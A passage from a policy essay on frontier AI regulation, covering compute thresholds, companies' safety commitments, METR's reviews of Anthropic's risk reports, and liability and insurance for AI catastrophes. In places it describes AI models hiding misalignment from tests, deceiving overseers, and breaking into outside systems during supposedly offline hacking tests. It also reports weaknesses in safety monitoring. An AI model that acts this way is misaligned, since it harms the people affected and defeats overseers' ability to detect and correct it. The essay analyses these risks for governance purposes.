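Hooker's warning now looks right about the American threshold. Jared Kaplan's article on perplexity, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A participant in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

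There may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26. But he had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models started at about 3 × 10^26, and now thinks some of them took less than 10^26. According to Kaplan, public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. A regulator who relied on them could easily have put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

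Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only about a sixth as much computing as the year before to reach the same level of capability. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains that researchers get such figures by comparing the growth in models' capabilities with the computing used to train them, and estimating how much of the improvement came from better software.

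At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations this year will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. The compute required will drop below the EU's threshold in about 15 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold a year, at which the drop would take 25 months.

The sixfold rate may not apply to small training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. A startup might therefore need considerably more than 2.8 × 10^24 operations to match today's frontier in two years. Even the slower estimate would make a fixed compute threshold in a statute obsolete within a few years.

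Lowering the compute threshold would cover more companies. Anthropic's draft federal bill sets it at 10^25 operations, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A training run of that size costs roughly $14 million, and will cost less as chips improve, so his worry is reasonable if the duties are expensive, but much weaker if a startup only has to send the government a short notice. Heim and Koessler expected that better algorithms would be a reason to lower a threshold, and that evidence that the models it covers are mostly harmless would be a reason to raise it.

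### Distillation and computing after training

Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to produce examples and trains a smaller "student" model on them. Because the student can learn from worked answers rather than from raw text alone, it can nearly match the teacher on chosen tasks with much less training compute.

Suppose Larkspur's finished model, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, generates millions of solutions to security problems. Larkspur then trains a student model on them with 2 × 10^25 operations. The student may be nearly as good at hacking, but it is far below California's threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, the EU AI Act's explanatory text counts the computing used to generate synthetic data toward the student's total. The text doesn't clearly count the much larger amount used to train the original model. California's definition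 doesn't mention synthetic data.

A model can also do better if it uses more compute after training, whether by reasoning at greater length, trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer, or working as a team of agents. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so Larkspur's model uses about 1.3 × 10^15 operations on a 1,000-token answer. If it generates 10 million tokens on a hard problem, it uses 10,000 times as many. Neither amount counts toward a training-compute threshold, so the law classifies the model the same way for every user, even though a criminal who can afford a lot of compute may get much more dangerous help from it than one who can't.

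### What California's definitions cover

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the original training run. Fine-tuning, or further training on narrower material, usually took about 1% as much computing, and other companies often repeated it on the same model. But they also cited estimates that improvements after the original run could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training, so California's decision to count it looks sensible. California's definition, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, includes later training only when the developer itself does it.

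To be a frontier developer under S.B. 53, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. This sensibly spares a startup that makes small changes to somebody else's frontier model, but it also leaves a gap. Suppose Larkspur does the original training run with 8 × 10^25 operations and sells the weights to an independent company, which adds 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model is above the threshold, yet neither company seems to have used enough computing to be a frontier developer. If the buyer were a Larkspur subsidiary, a judge might treat the two as one company, but the definition mentions affiliates only for counting revenue.

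S.B. 1047 set a separate threshold for the compute used to fine-tune a model. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it at 3 × 10^25 operations. The version in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million and would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds.

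A bigger gap is the treatment of small models from large developers. Once Larkspur has trained one frontier model, it seems to remain a frontier developer, because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" such a model. But its main duties apply only to its frontier models. If Larkspur trains a better model next year with 5 × 10^25 operations, it can release that model without a transparency report and leave it out of its safety framework. If the model deceives Larkspur's engineers, the law encourages a report but doesn't require one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the exclusion of models below the threshold among the late amendments to S.B. 53.

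By Kaplan's figures, S.B. 53's reporting duties appear not to apply to most of the Claude models released this year. Anthropic can choose to publish safety reports on those models, but California passed the law so that the public wouldn't have to depend on voluntary reporting.

Correcting the threshold will be slow. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered, but now only the legislature can. The Department of Technology, which has invited public comments through its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, must make its first recommendations by January 2027. If the legislature then takes a year to act, the same capability may need only a sixth as much computing by the time the new threshold takes effect. The European Commission can move faster by designating smaller models.

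### Other ways to decide who is covered

Every alternative to compute also has weaknesses.

| Trigger | How a developer could game it | Whom it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Distill a larger model, or divide the training between companies | Developers with efficient methods |
| Capability tests | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly | Models with abilities that nobody thought to test |
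| Perplexity | Rely more on reinforcement learning | Models that are ordinary at predicting text but excellent at hacking |
| Revenue | Delay sales, or let a partner collect the money | A rich laboratory with no product |
| Research spending | Relabel the spending, or have a partner pay for computing | Companies that copy frontier models cheaply |
| Designation by a regulator | Lobby officials, or keep the model secret | Models that officials haven't heard of |

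Capability tests come closest to measuring what worries legislators, but the results come late and depend on how hard the testers try. Someone also has to decide which models to test, so Heim and Koessler would use compute to select models and then test those. This could work well if the compute threshold is low, but models below the threshold would never be tested.

Heim and Koessler also discuss effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. If Larkspur's methods are six times as efficient as those of a chosen base year, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations counts as 1.2 × 10^26. Using effective compute would largely solve the problem of obsolescence, but an official would have to measure the efficiency of algorithms that Larkspur keeps secret.

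Perplexity makes a similar adjustment automatically. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus calls it much better than compute alone for this reason. Kaplan agrees that perplexity can help forecast a model's strength after its original training. But it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so it would be more useful as a second trigger alongside compute than as the only trigger.

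Revenue mostly indicates whether a company can afford a compliance department. S.B. 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Research spending is a better sign of ambition, and efficiency gains have weakened it less because leading developers have generally spent the savings on stronger models. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists revenue and compute alongside a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion in capital raised for AI, $500 million in yearly research spending and 500 AI employees. It also has a separate requirement about frontier capabilities. A company would find it hard to disguise all of these signs.

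Designation is the most flexible trigger because officials can respond to a model that no formula covers, though it also gives them the most discretion. They can designate only what they know about, which is a serious limit for models that a company uses internally.

The legislature could close the gap in S.B. 53 fairly simply for established developers. Larkspur remains a frontier developer after its first large run, so the law's duties could be extended to any later Larkspur model that is at least as capable as its frontier models, however much compute it took to train. Larkspur could still test the later model badly, but training it efficiently would no longer exempt it from those duties.

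This wouldn't reach a newcomer that had never done a large training run. At the sixfold rate, and at $2 an hour for a chip, a developer in two years could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today for about $4 million. A revenue, spending or compute threshold low enough to include that newcomer would also include many harmless startups. Officials would have to find the dangerous model by testing or designation, and might not hear of it until after its release.

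## Do companies keep their safety promises, with and without a law?

Many recent frontier models seem to fall below the American compute threshold, so the public still depends on their developers' voluntary promises. Researchers have checked some of these promises, but usually only against documents the companies chose to publish.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most systematic check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored 16 companies' public records up to the end of 2024 against eight commitments they had made to the Biden White House. Seven of the companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

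The commitments were too vague to score directly. In one, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could say it had done. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. A company got a point for a question only if its own published documents showed that the answer was yes, so leaks and press reports didn't count.

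Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged only a little over 50%.

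A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company might have excellent security and sensibly say nothing about it, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some of the 16 companies also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Scores can also be too high, since a company would get full marks for a document describing a practice its employees ignored.

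The scores mostly measure how much companies say about keeping their promises. They can't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company may get credit for something it would have done anyway. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making such promises, companies publicly report what they did about each one and whether they would have done it otherwise.

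The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check on one point, because the companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by the end of 2025. xAI released a draft in time for the summit and promised a revised version within three months, but didn't publish it until August. Publication is a weak test, though, because a company can publish a framework and then not follow it.

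METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a newer comparison that relied on access to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that they use internally. This is much better evidence than a search of company websites, but participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

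### Changing the promise

Companies have also changed or departed from their promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety documentation it had promised the White House for significant new models. It described the release as experimental and published a model card about three weeks later.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment. The clause allowed for the kind of racing between developers that worries supporters of binding rules.

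Anthropic's change in February 2026 was more striking because its Responsible Scaling Policy had been the best-known promise to stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored S.B. 53. According to Calvin, version 3 of the policy abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks, whatever its rivals did.

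Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He thinks Anthropic's costly safety decisions far outweigh Calvin's list. Those decisions include very strict biology filters, the delay of Mythos, and support for S.B. 53, which Anthropic wanted to be stronger. Amodei also argues that a responsible company influences the rest of the industry much more if it is at the frontier. That is a coherent reason not to stop alone, but it also suggests that a promise to do so was never very reliable, since the company would have had to keep it just when it would lose the most influence by stopping.

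Some companies have done more than they promised and more than American law required. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety after their models misbehaved in a series of incidents.

A company can also fall short without knowing it. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that one of its safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. It retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Reviewers scoring the company from public documents could not have found this gap while it was open.

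Anthropic comes up so often partly because it publishes so much. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers several embarrassing admissions in the company's 186-page August report, including that it had run unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources and without monitoring. Ranking companies by the number of failures on record would therefore favor those that admitted the fewest.

### Eleven months of S.B. 53

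The leading developers already had safety frameworks when S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026, so the fact that they have them now is not evidence that the law works. More useful evidence would be what happened to the frameworks once the state could punish a company for departing from them.

Anthropic publishes a second safety framework, called a "frontier compliance framework", alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin describes the new document as weaker, with no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. If the compliance framework is what counts under S.B. 53, California could fine Anthropic for breaking a promise in it. Penalizing the company for breaking a promise that appears only in the scaling policy would be harder, because the state would probably have to show that Anthropic had made a misleading statement. Amodei defends both the second framework and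 the changes to the scaling policy on grounds of flexibility.

Commentators have also found little to enforce in some of the other documents, such as xAI's minimal framework. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz finds no hard commitments in Anthropic's new policy and wonders whether the company wanted to ensure it could never violate California or New York law.

Critics of disclosure laws predicted this, but the timing doesn't prove that the law caused it. OpenAI loosened its framework five months before Newsom signed S.B. 53, and competition gives companies a reason to weaken their promises whether or not a state enforces them. California could counter that pressure by specifying how detailed a framework must be. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed the right level of detail among the choices the state had to make.

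The best-known allegation of a violation involves vague wording in OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking S.B. 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high", and the Midas Project said that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own, which OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it didn't think this model could do.

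If the attorney general had taken the case, the state would have had to prove what OpenAI's own sentence meant, and OpenAI could have argued that it had read the sentence reasonably and in good faith. The company could also rewrite the sentence afterward. No fine under S.B. 53 has become public.

Companies' incident reports go confidentially to California's cybersecurity center, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The National Law Review reports that the state has until January 1, 2027, to publish its first summary. Until it does, the public can't tell how many incidents companies have reported or whether they reported them on time.

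The clearest effects of S.B. 53 so far are that companies face a legal risk if they depart from a framework, and that the state receives some information in confidence. Outside reviews of risk reports began before the law took effect, and it doesn't require these reviews.

### Who signed the European Code

Most of the leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and complained that the rest of the Code would harm innovation and that its copyright rules overreached.

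Meta still has to comply with the Act. It is a little encouraging for the Code's safety chapter that even xAI, which disliked the rest of the Code, accepted it. But several of the signatories had been writing safety frameworks for years, so signing may have committed them to little that was new.

There is hardly any enforcement record, because the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026 and its investigations of technology companies usually take years. Signatories also send their reports on each model to the AI Office rather than publishing them, so an outsider trying to repeat the White House study for the Code would often have no document to score.

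### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has let METR read the unpublished versions of several risk reports, which makes it possible to compare what a developer tells the public with what it tells an outside expert. The practice began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer didn't intend) "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report.

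Later reviews were more critical. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but was less confident than Anthropic that the company's tests were sensitive enough to detect a misaligned model. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research.

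The August 2026 report covered February to July and raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". It focused on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims first that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and then that the misalignment the company knows about would do little harm. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere. If a model is misaligned only in particular situations, the company expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophes.

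The third claim, about severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of how the company trained these models, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic says that some of these, taken alone, show only that misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

The strength of such an argument depends on whether the lines of evidence could all fail for the same reason. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, has four checks, each with a one in five chance of missing a badly misaligned model. If the checks are independent, all four will miss it only once in 625 times. But if the model can tell when it is being tested, and behaves well whenever it can tell, that might defeat all four checks, and the chance that they all miss it could be close to one in five. Anthropic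 lists undetected awareness of testing among the limitations of its report.

METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call the review "relatively lightweight". Their only evidence was the internal version of the report, and they did not examine the models or the company's records themselves. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

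METR thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But it gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

This agreement is much less reassuring than it looks, because it depends mainly on the model's limited capability. If the risk were low mainly because of safeguards, the company could hope to keep it low by improving them. But limited capability offers less protection with every new model, and the company whose report METR was reviewing is working hard to make its models more capable.

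Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of all 186 public pages would therefore have had too favorable a view of one of the main safeguards.

### What deeper access found

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff that access, along with company hardware and a place to work, and gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to Akinai's article for a Japanese news site, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

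On November 5 METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of the August report said about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators,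 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public sentence is hard to call false, because it matched Anthropic's best guess. But it left out Anthropic's doubt, the detail a regulator would most have wanted to know about a company so close to the threshold. S.B. 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an official who had only the public version would have had no reason to suspect an omission.

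Preparing for an outside reader can also help a company find its own mistakes. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' computers during hacking tests that were supposed to be offline. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), employees assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, and scanning it revealed a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

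However, giving METR access to evidence doesn't give other researchers access to it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the redactions also prevent other researchers from checking METR's reasoning. METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

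Cotra thinks the evidence itself should be public wherever possible. Financial audits can be done in private because accountants agree on how to count money, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass the test. An auditor's verdict is therefore one expert opinion, and other experts need the evidence to challenge it.

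*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic could take back any power METR has over it, and METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

The complaint about closeness is fair, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times in one year, which a captured reviewer would probably have avoided. The complaint about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably end the arrangement, and neither California nor the European Union requires any developer to make a similar one. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework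 could do the job properly and miss everything METR found in the unpublished version.

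## Can liability and insurance deter a disaster no company could pay for?

A reviewer can point out weak safeguards, and the threat of a lawsuit is supposed to make the developer pay to fix them, but for the largest disasters that threat is much too small.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a precaution that halves the risk is worth $500 million to society. But the company can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million and the precaution saves it only $25 million. If the precaution costs $200 million, the company will refuse it, even if it knows the odds exactly and would certainly lose in court.

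Shavell analyzed this judgment-proof problem in 1986. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, but finished the research before joining, and the company didn't fund it.

Trout doubts that inability to pay is the industry's main problem. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid a $20 billion judgment, though many startups couldn't. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout puts more weight on overconfidence and the race between companies. That seems reasonable for a $20 billion accident. But Oxford Law Blogs cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and a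 company worth $3 trillion could pay less than a fifth of that.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages to make companies pay for catastrophes that could have happened but didn't. Courts award these damages on top of compensation, normally to punish very bad conduct. Weil would also have courts award them when a small accident reveals a much larger risk.

In Weil's example, an AI has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. Honest recruiting fails, so the AI deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in ordinary damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive another $20 million.

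An award of $2 billion deters fully only if the near miss was certain to happen. If its probability was *q*, the company's expected payment when it deployed the system was only *q* × $2 billion, so full deterrence would require an award of $2 billion divided by *q*.

| Chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit | Award needed | Could a $50 billion company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | Yes |
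| 20% | $10 billion | Yes |
| 4% | $50 billion | Only by giving up everything it has |
| 1% | $200 billion | No |

The full proposal, which Weil sets out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, partly deals with this. A plaintiff's punitive damages would be

*N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, $2 billion in the example. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own ordinary damages, and *C*ₜ is the total ordinary damages that the company should have expected to cause. If the drug trial had a 10% chance of going wrong, *C*ₜ is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each patient's share is a tenth of *N*, and the hundred patients together receive $20 billion, the amount full deterrence requires. However, Weil also suggests that courts could estimate *C*ₜ from the harm the system actually did. That would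 raise *C*ₜ to $10 million and reduce the total award to $2 billion, a tenth of the amount required.

The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halved this kind of injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would cut it by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average across all the injuries that victims could sue over. A company therefore can't reduce its expected punitive damages just by fixing harmless-looking faults, unless it fixes so many that nobody sues. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil acknowledges the danger that a developer might remove every harm small enough to end up in court and leave the catastrophic risk as it was.

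The proposal also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil says in *Your AI Breaks It?* that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that with only ten they probably wouldn't deter the most extreme risks. Insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, so covering a $1 trillion catastrophe would take about 100 near misses per catastrophe. In the drug example, that means a 20% chance of a near miss. That ratio may be realistic for an AI that is clumsy or cares only about finishing its current task, but a model that behaved well until it was sure it could get away with serious harm would produce no near misses beforehand.

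American law is also a serious obstacle. Courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they have been reluctant to approve awards that are a high multiple of the ordinary damages, which in the example is 200. State courts could drop the malice or recklessness requirement themselves, but Weil told AXRP not to expect this from judges, who have ignored a similar argument by Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky for decades. A statute could both change the requirement and give companies clear notice, which might ease the constitutional concern about large awards.

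### What insurance could add

Insurance can encourage care even without a near miss, because the company pays premiums every year. If the insurer can see how careful the company is, it can charge more for carelessness or refuse coverage. A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against losses it would never pay, so a law would have to require coverage. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out that insurance also probably won't work without liability, since a company that can't be sued has nothing to insure.

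Compulsory cover wouldn't solve the problem of the $200 million precaution, though. Trout estimates that a company can assemble at most about $20 billion of cover from private insurers. With that much cover, the $50 billion company and its insurers would have $70 billion at stake, and halving a 0.1% risk would reduce their expected loss by $35 million. The insurers have no financial reason to care about damage above their limits.

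The case for insurance therefore depends on smaller disasters. Suppose the same precaution also halves a 2% chance of a $20 billion accident, which reduces expected losses by another $200 million. A company that judged the risk correctly would now take the precaution without insurance, but one that was overconfident, or afraid of losing a month to a rival, might not. An insurer that wasn't competing with the rival could make the precaution a condition of cover. Trout expects that preventing insurable disasters would also prevent some uninsurable ones, which is true only if the two kinds have similar causes.

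Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers can more than offset this where companies' own incentives to be careful are already poor, as with rare disasters that hurt strangers. This works better when the insurer specializes in one industry and has few competitors, since otherwise a rival can win its customers after it has paid for research that made them safer. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, have the best record. Trout also prefers strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, because under negligence an insurer can save money by hiring good lawyers instead of preventing accidents. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised the cost of insuring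 against their injuries by more than the extra safety was worth.

Even under good conditions, insurance is much less effective against deliberate attacks than against accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI. This is a large gap, because a terrorist attack with a pathogen is one of the main dangers that the frontier statutes address.

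### How well insurers have priced disasters

Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. Later accident data were much closer to the insurers' estimate. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies that covers the plants' liability, employs nuclear engineers, inspects each site and adds surcharges based on what it finds.

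Insurers did far worse with terrorism, which they typically covered in standard commercial policies at no extra charge before September 11, 2001. After the attacks cost them $32.5 billion, many excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

Life insurers plan for epidemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19. But companies that insured businesses against interruption hadn't expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses, partly because courts rejected exclusions the insurers had thought were clear.

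In cyber insurance, the NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet they paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. Claims rose steeply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic and the sudden move to remote work.

Trout concludes that insurers price dangers fairly well once they have recognized them, even with little data. This is encouraging for AI, since its main catastrophic risks are already widely recognized. But insurers' profits show only that they charged enough, since an insurer can make money from careless customers by charging them all more. Of the four cases, only nuclear power offers much evidence that insurers improved safety, and a strict public regulator was inspecting the same plants.

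### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think cyber insurance did little to improve customers' security. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires that missed how a company had set up its defenses. They could have inspected customers more closely, but brokers and customers wanted a quick process and could go to a competitor.

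As a result, most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry. If an insurer priced AI risk this way, Larkspur, the imaginary developer, would pay the same premium whether or not it spent $20 million on better monitoring. Insurers also struggled to learn which defenses worked. After an attack, the lawyers insurers provided sometimes kept investigators' findings out of the records so nobody could use them in a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff say the surge in ransomware claims began in 2019, so the pandemic can't explain all of it.

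They expect AI to be harder still, because few insurers employ people who can examine a model and because experts disagree about which safeguards work.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) accepts much of this history but draws a different lesson. Trout writes that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and insist on basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. AI models are also easier to test than reactors, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails. Even a crude premium based only on how widely a company deployed its models would discourage it from deploying them too fast.

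Frontier AI has so few developers that an insurer could send a team of specialists to each one, instead of a questionnaire as in cyber insurance. This difference favors Trout's argument, but auditors and regulators want to hire the same scarce specialists. Both sides support laws that make developers disclose their safeguards, partly because insurers need the data.

### What insurers cover in 2026

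For now, insurers are mostly trying to avoid AI risk. By late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, and another insurer, Mosaic, had complained that the technology was too much of a "black box" (Financial Times, cited in Riedenstein, 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*). CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

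Older policies that don't mention AI may still pay for ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information, because courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favor. Startups including Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are competing to offer or support insurance written for AI. But Trout wrote in a 2025 article that existing policies almost certainly exclude catastrophes involving war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, or the failure of critical infrastructure. By January 2026, according to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't buy enough insurance for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they faced.

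*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that private insurers could just about cover an AI catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions, and almost nothing larger. Catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers explains in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, could add some capacity. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer. If a disaster defined in the contract happened, the fund would pay for losses and the investors would lose their money.

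### Making developers buy cover

Trout would require a few frontier developers to each carry at least $2 billion or so of insurance against specific catastrophes. The policies couldn't contain the usual exclusions, such as those for chemical and biological weapons or infrastructure failures. The insurer would need a high financial rating and couldn't be a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives, which would have little independence to act as a check on their parent companies.

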